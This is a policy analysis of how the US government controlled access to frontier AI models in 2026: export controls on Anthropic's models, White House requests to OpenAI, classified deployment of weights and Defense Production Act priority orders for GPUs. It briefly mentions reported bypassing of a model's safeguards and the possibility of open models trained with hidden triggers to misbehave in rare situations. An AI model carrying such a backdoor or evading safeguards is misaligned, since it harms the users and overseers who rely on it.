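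The White House's limits also affected government users. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the agency, which perhaps has the most use for the model, lost access in June. In April, the White House had opposed adding new private users partly to protect the government's own access.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for everyone. A short list of organisations is easier to vet than the general public, which may explain why the more dangerous model returned first.

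The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, ending an 18-day suspension. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model or to provide it to foreign nationals in the United States (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, DW reports, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Lutnick said publicly that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Other developers cannot tell from either phrase what their models would have to do to avoid the same treatment.

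### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

OpenAI received a request, not a directive, from the White House to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. A source told CNN that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, to roughly 20 unnamed customers.

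OpenAI was vague in public about how much control the government had. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) quotes the company's statement, which referred to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That could simply mean that OpenAI sent officials a list. But in an internal memo, chief executive Sam Altman said the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo is stronger evidence of what happened, since Altman was explaining to his own staff why they could not release the model normally.

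OpenAI said it did not want this process to become the long-term default and expected to release the model more widely within weeks. By August, GPT-5.6 Sol was its main model.

The two cases left companies unsure which part of the government was in charge. The order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department, while the request to OpenAI came from the White House. The voluntary framework that might have settled this did not yet exist.

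### Gold Eagle and the two accounts of July

In mid-July, the administration launched Gold Eagle, the software vulnerability clearinghouse that Trump had called for in the June order. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes a system for receiving reports of flaws, checking them and deciding which to fix first. The system is also meant to stop several organisations from scanning the same software. The Treasury manages it with help from other departments and private companies. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that officials said they would use commercial models, including Mythos, to find flaws.

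A few days later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) gave a very different account. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was now dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. One person said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases through programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak. An unnamed source also told CNBC that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving them.

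A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases, that companies take part in testing and meetings voluntarily, and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

The official's version accurately describes the executive order, which creates no duty to cooperate, but it is hard to accept as an account of June. Anthropic withdrew Fable because it had received a legal directive, and Altman's memo described the government approving customers. The two versions may partly describe the same events, since OpenAI was free to refuse the White House's request but had just seen the Commerce Department shut down a rival's best models in one evening.

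The claim about Gold Eagle has less support. It comes from an unnamed source, and neither the order nor the official announcement gives the clearinghouse any role in choosing a model's users. The order covers trusted partners in a separate section, and the source may have confused the two.

OpenAI released the public version of GPT-6 Astra widely in September, but federal officials continued to help test the model's advanced cyber functions and review applicants for Anthropic's top tier. Federal influence had therefore lasted longest over small groups with the strongest tools, roughly where the June order had placed it.

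### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework in time for the August 1 deadline. The White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The White House invited industry partners to a meeting to discuss the framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but as of September 10 it had still not published the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

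Keeping the test itself secret may be justified, because a published list of tasks would help developers train for them and might show attackers what to try. But that is not a reason to withhold the rules for choosing partners. By September, companies were competing for places in the trusted-partner programme without understanding how it worked. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". This is a mild form of run, in which companies rush for a place on the list because they fear being left out.

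In late August, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The deputy director did not name the companies taking part in a testing programme in which the agency had a key role.

### Customer, tester and gatekeeper

The NSA may want all models for testing or for use in its daily work. Testing would require each model for a few weeks, along with enough compute to run the tests. Daily use would require an ongoing share of every developer's capacity. Neither purpose requires the NSA to decide who else gets a model. Reports of federal "access" often fail to distinguish between testing models, using them and deciding who else gets them.

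| Role | What officials do | Examples from 2026 | Effect on private users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Use a model for government work | The NSA's use of Mythos | Competition for capacity when it is short |
| Tester | Examine a model before release | The CAISI agreements; the 30-day access period | A possible delay |
| Gatekeeper | Approve or exclude other users | The Fable 5 suspension; the GPT-5.6 preview | Loss of access, or a wait for approval |

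The roles can conflict when one government holds all of them. In April, officials who were worried about their own service as customers used their influence over access to keep other customers out. Officials who already have the model lose little by refusing the next applicant, and they gain if capacity is tight.

The NSA could easily end up using the models it tests. If it receives a model with the safeguards disabled, it has the strongest version, and the June order does not clearly stop it from using that version in operations. The agency also spies on foreign networks, sometimes through unpatched flaws. Yet its director decides which models the framework covers, and it helps design the process for choosing which companies will use those models to find and patch flaws. The NSA may handle these competing interests responsibly, but outsiders cannot check while the framework is secret.

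The government can also set policy when it buys a model. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives great power to whichever agency negotiates the contract. Other agencies that dislike the result then look for exceptions, as civilian agencies did after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Whether officials should choose the users

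The best argument for federal control is that developers lack both the government's classified intelligence and the incentives to choose users well. Much of the harm from a misused model falls on people who are not its customers, such as patients at a hospital shut down by attackers, and a developer competing for sales may give that harm too little weight. Even some critics of the June suspension accept that the government needs some power over access. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Brad Carson, who heads the AI safety group Public First, told CNN that recalling dangerous models could be appropriate, but described the handling of Fable as "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

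Officials could also help small defenders whom the companies overlook, as Trump's instructions on rural hospitals and community banks suggest. But the lists that officials influenced in June did not obviously favour small organisations. The Mythos 5 group consisted of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and nobody had named the GPT-5.6 customers.

A government that chooses who may use a model can also reward friends and punish critics. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the executive order's trusted-partner provision could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Wayne Crews of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute praised the order for rejecting formal licensing but saw a growing government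 role in selecting partners (CEI, *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*). Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that political appointees were deciding company by company who got access, without a law or any oversight.

Anthropic, which had a bad relationship with the administration, received an order, while OpenAI received a request. This difference does not prove favouritism. Anthropic's Fable 5 was already public and officials believed that someone had bypassed its safeguards, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was still unreleased, so a request was enough to delay it. Either fair judgment or vindictiveness could explain both decisions, and without published criteria outsiders cannot tell which did.

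Delay matters because early access is meant to give defenders a lead. A 30-day review would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected its lead to last, not counting any delay in approving the partners. Agencies could offset some of that loss by spending the month finding flaws and passing them to the organisations that can fix them, which Gold Eagle might help them do. Fable's users got no such benefit from the 18 days they went without it.

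Foreign developers do not wait for American reviews. On July 17, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, CNBC reports. Sacks responded that the United States would lose the AI race if it "bogged" itself down in rules that other countries ignored. His argument is stronger against long suspensions than against a short test, and it assumes that the foreign model matches the American models in the restricted abilities as well as in general performance. But the June ban also gave foreign customers a reason to doubt American suppliers while the State Department was trying to bring allies into a US-led technology coalition. A State Department representative told Combs that promoting American technology and protecting it were compatible.

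The government's legal basis is weakest when officials choose among American users. Their requests have no legal force, and the June order is voluntary and creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company left off a partner list could not sue under it. Export controls are binding, but they concern foreign nationals and foreign destinations. They stopped Americans from using Fable only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones. A developer with a short list of verified American customers might have kept serving them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind, so Anthropic would have had little precedent for a challenge.

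A law could let officials restrict a model but require them to publish their criteria, decide by a deadline and hear appeals. That would address much of the concern about favouritism and uncertainty, though some delay would remain. The case for testing is stronger than the case for choosing customers, because testers can find dangers the developer missed and don't have to decide which customers deserve the model. If a test reveals a serious danger, officials need some way to act on it, but they can restrict the dangerous functions to a vetted group without approving each member themselves.

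## Model weights and chips held on classified government networks

Some government work can't go through a developer's servers, even with priority access. An analyst who uses a hosted model to search intercepted messages has to send it the messages, and even a question that contains no secret data can reveal what an agency is looking for. US intelligence agencies do this work on classified networks that never connect to the public internet. A model is useful there only if the network holds a copy of its weights and enough chips to run it.

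Agencies can handle some problems on their unclassified networks, which run on ordinary commercial data centres. Former intelligence officials said this could expose classified information, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

### Getting a model inside

The agency first needs an approved site. The Pentagon grades its networks by "impact level". Level 6 holds data classified up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The data centres behind classified clouds are physically separate from commercial ones and have stricter security rules, so a cloud company can't quickly convert a commercial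 building to classified use, even if it already holds the right chips.

Next, someone has to bring in the weights, which can fit on a single portable drive. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), according to Grogan (2026) in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. At one byte per parameter, the file is about 671 gigabytes. Staff can carry the drive into the building and check the file's digital fingerprint against the original's to confirm that nobody altered it on the way.

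A developer can replace a hosted model for all its customers in an evening, but on a sealed network every new version, and every fix to the software that screens requests, needs another delivery and another check. If the new version needs newer chips, the agency may have to rebuild the site before it can run it.

Isolation also stops the developer from watching for misuse in the usual way, because its ordinary staff can't see the requests. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an arrangement the company negotiated with the Pentagon in February to address this. OpenAI runs and updates the screening software itself. It supplies the model only through a cloud, never on equipment in the field, and only with safeguards. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the department.

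OpenAI says that this arrangement lets it check independently that the Pentagon respects its limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The check is only partly independent, because the government decides who gets a clearance and cleared staff could not publish secrets they came across. OpenAI can end the contract if it discovers that the Pentagon has broken it.

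### Venado

The clearest public example of a frontier model on a government-owned machine is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Its Venado supercomputer dates from 2024 and has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. In January 2025, the lab announced a partnership to install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network. OpenAI's o3 model was running there by August 28 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

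Those seven months are probably close to a best case, because the laboratory already had the chips, the building and the cooling. Even so, OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month that the laboratory announced o3 was running, so ChatGPT users could use a newer model than the nuclear scientists had on their secure machine.

Venado serves researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. These laboratories don't compete with private users for its dedicated stock of 2,560 chips, but they still have to share the chips among projects such as research on the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats.

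In its first year, Venado supported research on materials, disease treatment and the electricity grid. After the move, Los Alamos reserved it for national security, so other researchers lost access. The laboratory had always planned this change, and it expected to install another AI machine for basic science in 2026.

The August announcement omits the details that matter most for control: how OpenAI delivered the weights, who may update them, and whether anyone at the company can see what the scientists ask. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called Venado an exception when he urged Congress to fund more dedicated government compute.

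### The Pentagon's eight agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. It named seven companies in the morning (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services) and added Oracle later that day. SpaceX now includes xAI, which makes the Grok models. According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, all eight would provide resources for Levels 6 and 7.

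Some of the companies permitted to deploy already had contracts, while others were still settling the details, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense. The Pentagon gave no dates or prices. It pointed instead to GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform, where 1.3 million staff had sent "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. That averages about 3 to 14 prompts per person per month, so most people were using it lightly. The Pentagon also counted hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which may have used much more compute than the people typing questions.

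Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was irresponsible to rely on a single partner. He was clearly referring to Anthropic, whose Claude models were already running on classified networks as part of Maven, a military toolkit from the software company Palantir. Having several suppliers makes the Pentagon less vulnerable if one prohibits a particular use, goes bankrupt or falls behind.

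Offering several models takes more chips than offering one, because operators have to load each model's weights into the chips' memory before anyone can use it. If each model needs 50 chips, five models tie up 250, even when everyone is using the same one. Operators can swap models in and out, but users then have to wait. A commercial cloud with hundreds of thousands of chips can spare the extra ones more easily than a small classified cloud can.

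The agreements are also hard to judge because the Pentagon hasn't published them. In a July 6 letter, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to provide the full text and to say whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. OpenAI had published parts of its February agreement, and Warren asked whether the May version used the same language.

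### The intelligence agencies' chip shortage

Three weeks after the Pentagon's announcement, the New York Times reported that the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies could not properly test or use the latest versions of ChatGPT on their classified clouds. The agencies lacked the chips those versions needed, Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, the successor to the Grace Hopper chips used in Venado. The White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to Congress, partly for data centres that could house the new chips.

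The agencies mostly run their classified models on Amazon's cloud, and they hadn't set aside enough money in earlier years for buildings suited to Grace Blackwell chips, which need a lot of electricity and specialised liquid cooling. Even if Congress had paid at once, Amazon and the other providers would have needed a long time to build them. Amazon had announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government cloud in 2025.

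The agencies' shortage thus differs from the one private users faced in 2026. The agencies were short of Grace Blackwells in approved buildings. The $9 billion is only about 8% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in the quarter to October 2026, so their order would have been a small part of the market. Giving them priority for commercial chips would not have helped much, because they could not have used those machines for secret work.

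Anthropic's Mythos avoided the problem because it could also run on the previous generation of chips, though less efficiently than on the new ones. An agency with old chips can still gain a lot from a new model if the developer keeps it compatible. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using Mythos, although the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

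The shortage probably strengthened Anthropic's negotiating position. The Pentagon had demanded the right to put Claude to "any lawful use". The NSA contract that officials were finalising in May left that phrase out and barred using the model on Americans' data. White House officials wanted the contract to serve as a template for other companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The government may have conceded little, since the law already restricts the NSA and CIA from spying on Americans.

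OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon excluded the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies, which would need a separate deal. The NSA was close to a contract with Anthropic, even though the Pentagon was fighting that company. It had no contract with OpenAI, so more chips would not have given it the right to run ChatGPT.

An agency with a contract can also lose access because of its own government's decisions. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of limits imposed by the White House.

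### What Congress did with the requests

Congress usually handles such money in two steps. Authorisation bills set policy and spending limits, and appropriations bills provide the funds. Committee approval of either doesn't release any money. *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee approved its authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 in July and made AI a priority. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reports that three of the four House and Senate committees working on the defence budget had marked up their versions by August 11.

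Because the $9 billion request was secret and Congress normally sets intelligence spending in classified annexes, the public bills may never show what Congress did with it. The administration began moving $800 million, about 9% of the request, from other purposes to buy capacity sooner.

The Pentagon's own request was larger and more public, seeking $29.5 billion in fiscal 2027 for an "AI Arsenal" of secure data centres, supercomputers and GPUs (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). An official told DefenseScoop that the government would own this infrastructure. The law firm Greenberg Traurig instead lists $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* identifies a new $4.2 billion budget line. These figures probably overlap, so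 adding them would overstate the request.

Much of the money depended on a bill that might not pass. The administration requested the $4.2 billion entirely through reconciliation rather than the annual defence bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. In its 2027 plans, the administration assumed that a reconciliation bill would provide about $350 billion for defence, but senior Republican appropriators doubted that there would be one, according to Lackey (2026) in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*.

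The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moved into the annual budget nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests that had relied on that bill. New munitions contracts, the Golden Dome missile shield and F-35 fighters account for about $56 billion of this, if those categories don't overlap. That would leave at most $13 billion for everything else, including AI, compared with the $46 billion that Greenberg Traurig lists as a one-time request.

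In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to one-time funding on practical grounds, noting that almost a year after Congress passed an earlier reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's funds. Programmes funded this way also aren't covered by the stopgap laws that continue annual funding when Congress is late. The committee was mainly concerned with munitions, but its point applies even more to chips. Nvidia usually releases a new generation every year, so an agency that takes a year to place an order may start a generation behind. Chips also need regular replacement, which a single payment doesn't fund.

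Agencies must also pay for software. Commands buy most of their AI tools from the same accounts that fund training and maintenance, and the war with Iran had drained those accounts. In June the White House told national security agencies to adopt AI faster, but its request to Congress that month for an extra $87.6 billion included no dedicated money for AI software. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and he acknowledges the commercial interest.

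### Guarding more copies

Classified networks protect two kinds of secret, the government's data and the developer's model weights, and arguments about security often confuse them. Isolation protects the data well. It may also protect the copy of the weights on the network, but putting the weights there creates another copy that could be stolen.

Model weights are harder to steal from a sealed site than from a company that hosts its model for customers. The company has to connect the model to the internet, which exposes it to remote attackers. Stealing weights from a classified network takes an insider, physical access, or a way to tamper with deliveries. Such thefts do happen, as when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took a vast number of classified files from the agency in 2013. A large model fits on one drive.

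Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 10% chance each year of stealing a model's weights from its developer and a 2% chance of stealing them from a sealed government site. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 11.8% with one such site and 18.6% with five. Good security at the government sites can't bring the total risk below the developer's own 10% as long as the developer keeps a copy, which it needs to serve everyone else. The same reasoning applies with other percentages.

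A single sealed site therefore adds only modest risk if the developer is the easier target, as some evidence suggests. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Large developers also tend to run their models in several data centres, some owned by other companies. A government worried about theft would probably gain more by helping developers protect their existing copies than by refusing to keep one of its own. But the numbers also support using a few shared sites, like Venado, rather than a separate copy for every agency.

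Slow updates have one benefit here. An agency that is a generation behind holds a copy that is less valuable to steal.

Government testing may also expose model weights to theft. Developers often give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, versions of their models with weaker safeguards, and the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The report doesn't say whether CAISI receives the weights or tests the models on the developers' own servers. Testing on those servers creates no new copy, but if CAISI receives the weights, a thief who stole them would get a model that is ready for misuse. This may be only slightly worse than the theft of an ordinary copy, because a thief who holds the weights can remove the safety training cheaply.

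### Open weights as a route to control

An agency that runs a licensed model on its own machine still depends on the developer for new versions and must comply with the contract. Grogan argues that governments can escape this dependence with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A government that holds the weights doesn't need to worry about a vendor's policies, finances or staff clearances, and no vendor can take the model back. Michael described working with open-source suppliers as a new effort at the Pentagon.

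| Arrangement | Who runs the chips | What the developer can do after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer or its cloud supplier | Monitor, change or withdraw the model |
| Classified cloud, on OpenAI's terms | A cloud provider, for official users | Update the screening and check use through cleared staff |
| Government machine, licensed model | The agency | Withhold new versions and enforce the contract |
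| Government machine, open weights | The agency | Very little |

Grogan is right about withdrawal, because if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos, neither the company nor the White House could have used technical means to stop an agency from running a copy it already had. But a private copy on a government machine offers much of the same protection, since the developer can't switch it off remotely. Open weights add the legal freedom to change the model and use it for any purpose the licence allows.

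This freedom is worth less if the open models are worse or come from a rival. Grogan claims that open models have reached the frontier, but he also writes that the leading open reasoning models come mostly from Chinese institutions. A Chinese model on a sealed network can't send data back to China, but its developers could have trained it to behave badly in rare situations, such as when it reviews a certain kind of code, and testers might not find the trigger. The NSA's persistence with Mythos suggests that it didn't consider any open model an equal substitute in the spring of 2026. By July, China's Kimi K3 had narrowed the gap in general performance.

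Open weights still require chips to run. Grogan wrote in March that the cost of running models was approaching zero. Two months later, the intelligence agencies were asking for $9 billion because they couldn't run the newest models, and private customers were paying more each month to rent old GPUs. The cost of a single answer can fall while the total bill rises, because people ask for more answers and models use more compute on each.

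Grogan counts freedom from vendors' terms as a gain, and it is one for an agency that fears losing a tool in the middle of a war. But Warren argues in her letter that a standard of "all lawful use" leaves room for abuses, partly because no law bans lethal autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can buy large amounts of commercial data about Americans. A vendor can refuse to allow such uses, but that is a weak check, and vendors are unelected. If the Pentagon ran an open model on its own chips, it would not face even that check, so any limits would have to come from Congress, the courts or the department's own rules.

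## Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

A US agency that can pay for compute but can't get it soon enough can use the Defense Production Act to move up the queue. The Act dates from 1950, and its drafters had steel and tanks in mind, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021). It gives the president two powers over scarce goods and services. The priorities power lets the government place orders that a supplier must fill before its ordinary commercial orders. The allocations power lets the government tell suppliers how to divide what they have, even if it isn't buying anything itself.

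Officials use the Act for much more than weapons. Its definition of "national defense" has included the protection of critical infrastructure since 2003, according to *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024). The disaster agency FEMA uses the Act after hurricanes, and the Biden administration used it in 2022 to address a baby formula shortage.

### How a rated order works

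A rated order is a contract that the supplier must fill ahead of unrated ones. The Commerce Department sets the rules in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System regulation, and lets other departments, including Defense, place the orders. There are two ratings, DO and DX, and DX orders go ahead of DO orders. Defense Department leaders reserve DX for the few programmes they consider most urgent. Orders with the same rating rank equally, so a new DO order can't delay a DO order that the supplier has already accepted.

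The supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, though emergency orders can set much shorter deadlines. Once it accepts, it must reschedule other work as needed to deliver on time. It must also put the same rating on its orders for the parts it needs, and its suppliers must do the same, so a rating can pass from a shipyard to a pump maker to a foundry.

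A supplier that can't meet the delivery date must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It may refuse the order altogether if the customer won't accept its regular terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for an item or service it doesn't supply. These exceptions could decide a dispute over an AI model, though they rarely matter for steel plate.

Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company selling clusters worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but prison is not, and federal courts can also order a company to comply. A supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. The government still has to pay, so a rating doesn't help an agency that can't afford the order.

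The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted more than 2.5 million priority ratings in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or about 357,000 a year. Baker puts the Defense Department's use alone at over 300,000 a year. Most use of the Act is routine purchasing, despite its reputation for letting the government commandeer industry.

### One order for 4,000 GPUs

Suppose that a defence agency wants a cluster of 4,000 GPUs in May and places a DO-rated order with a cloud company. The company sells similar clusters to other customers, so it can't claim that it doesn't supply them. It has no spare GPUs, so it orders 4,000 from Nvidia and puts the agency's rating on the order. (In practice, a server maker would usually stand between the two.)

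Nvidia plans to ship 20,000 GPUs of this type in May and has promised them all. It owes 3,000 to a defence contractor with an earlier DO order, 9,000 to a large cloud company and 8,000 to a startup. The new order can't displace the contractor's, so it must come out of the 17,000 GPUs promised to the other two. The regulation doesn't say which of them should wait. Nvidia has good reason to protect the large cloud company, because customers of that kind provide more than half of its data-centre revenue. If it does, the startup gets only 4,000 of the 8,000 GPUs it was promised in May.

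| Customer | Before the new order | After a DO order for 4,000 | After a DX order for 19,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, through its cloud company | 0 | 4,000 | 19,000 |
| Contractor with earlier DO order | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Large cloud company, unrated | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Startup, unrated | 8,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

The DX rating matters in the last column, where a DO order for 19,000 GPUs could take only the 17,000 unrated ones. A DX order can take another 2,000 from the contractor.

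The startup's missing 4,000 GPUs slip to June. If Nvidia has promised all of its June output too, another customer's 4,000 slip to July, and the delay passes from customer to customer until Nvidia has GPUs to spare or someone cancels. The startup can't recover damages from Nvidia, because the Act protects suppliers who miss a delivery because they complied with a rated order.

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, where a U.S. priority rating has no legal force. The rating therefore changes who gets the finished chips, but it can't move Nvidia up the queue in Taiwan to get more made. It could apply to TSMC's plants in Arizona.

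Signing earlier would not have helped the startup, because a rated order takes priority over an unrated contract of any age. Only GPUs that Nvidia had already delivered would have been unaffected by the order. Frequent rated orders would therefore encourage private buyers to take delivery early and stockpile chips rather than rely on long contracts. Buyers could also seek rated work of their own. The regulation forbids a contractor from using a rating to get more than it needs for the rated work, but because GPUs are general-purpose, a contractor could run commercial jobs on them at night. An inspector would find this much harder to detect than missing steel.

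### Allocations

The Commerce regulation describes three ways to allocate. A set-aside requires a supplier to reserve capacity for rated orders that officials expect. A directive requires a company to do something or stop doing it. An allotment caps how much of a good a company may use for a given purpose. For a cloud company, these could mean keeping 10% of its GPUs free, pausing large commercial training runs, or limiting how many GPUs each customer may use for training. The set-aside is in effect a quota for official users, and the provider bears the cost of the idle chips until the orders arrive. An allocation does not need the supplier's agreement, unlike the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which grew out of the same Act but relies on contracts that airlines sign in advance.

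The Act bars the president from using these powers to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" without finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. The president must also find that the government can't meet its defence needs in any other way without seriously disrupting civilian supply.

Dodge implies that the president must make these findings before using the priorities power at all. That can't be right for ordinary rated orders, since the Defense Department places hundreds of thousands of them a year. An order for 4,000 GPUs would not control the general distribution of GPUs, but a programme that took most of Nvidia's output for a year probably would.

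### Whether the Act is in force

At the start of December 2026, most of the Act was due to expire on December 11. Congress has extended it three times since November 2025, each time for less than a year. The first extension, to January 30, 2026, came weeks after the Act's previous expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defence authorisation law then moved the date to September 30, according to the Service's 2026 report of the same title.

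The Act's latest extension came in a stopgap funding law that Trump signed on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). An August draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), contained the clause moving the expiry date to December 11. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities that the signed law extended. Trump used the Act again on October 22 to support oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

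A House bill would amend the Act and extend it by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Congress could also attach a shorter extension to another stopgap or to the next defence authorisation law. But Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on November 17 that the authorisation law was still unfinished and its future was uncertain.

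A few provisions never expire, including the one that protects suppliers from damages. If the rest of the Act lapsed, civilian agencies would probably suffer most, because the Commerce regulation also rests on separate laws that cover supplies for the armed forces. Repeated short extensions make the Act a poor basis for a compute programme that will take years to build.

### Buying chips for a public cloud

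Dodge, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, wants the federal government to own a public cloud that would compete with the few companies dominating the market and support research in the public interest. If Congress didn't fund it, Dodge argues, the president could start one by using the Act to buy the GPUs.

The purchase would come under Title III of the Act, which lets the president buy industrial resources and critical technology for the government's use or for resale. The president would have to find that GPUs are essential to national defence, that the market wouldn't supply enough without action, and that a purchase is the most cost-effective way to get them. Congress would have to approve spending above $50 million. But the president can waive these conditions in a national emergency, or by determining that a shortfall would severely impair national defence. Dodge notes that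 presidents often do. The priorities power would then put the government's order ahead of other buyers'.

The money would come from the Defense Production Act Fund, which can hold $750 million in addition to the current year's appropriation. Congress put in $588 million in fiscal 2024. At an assumed $30,000 per GPU, $750 million would buy 25,000 GPUs, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $750 million about every 15 hours in the quarter to October 2026. The fund could pay for a useful machine for researchers, but not a serious competitor to the commercial clouds.

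The argument that national defence requires a public cloud is weaker than the argument that GPUs qualify as a critical technology. Dodge suggests that the president could cite chip shortages and the risk of cyberattacks on private clouds, but the evidence for a shortage varies from month to month, and attackers could also target a public cloud. Courts might still defer to the president on national security.

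Dodge concedes that government purchases could displace important private uses while chips are scarce. A 2022 Government Accountability Office report, which Dodge cites, gives the example of a manufacturer of lifesaving medical equipment losing chips to a defence order. If the public cloud then served university researchers and small companies, the government would be using its priority to take chips from some private users and provide computing time to others.

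### Keeping allocation for emergencies

Baker, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is more cautious. Baker argues that the government should use some parts of the Act for AI now, such as its financial incentives for domestic production and its power to survey industry. Allocation should be kept for emergencies, such as a war or an AI breakthrough that gave another country a decisive advantage. Baker also wants Congress to update the law to close its gaps before an emergency occurs.

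Part of the reasoning comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, the Trump administration invoked the Act prominently but at first used it sparingly, and hospitals remained short of masks and gowns. The Biden administration announced its plans to use the Act in advance and worked out with industry what was needed. It then prioritized supply contracts that allowed Merck to help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Baker concludes that companies respond better to an order when they have had time to prepare. Preparation would matter at least as much for compute, because a cloud company has to decide which customers to move and how to save their work.

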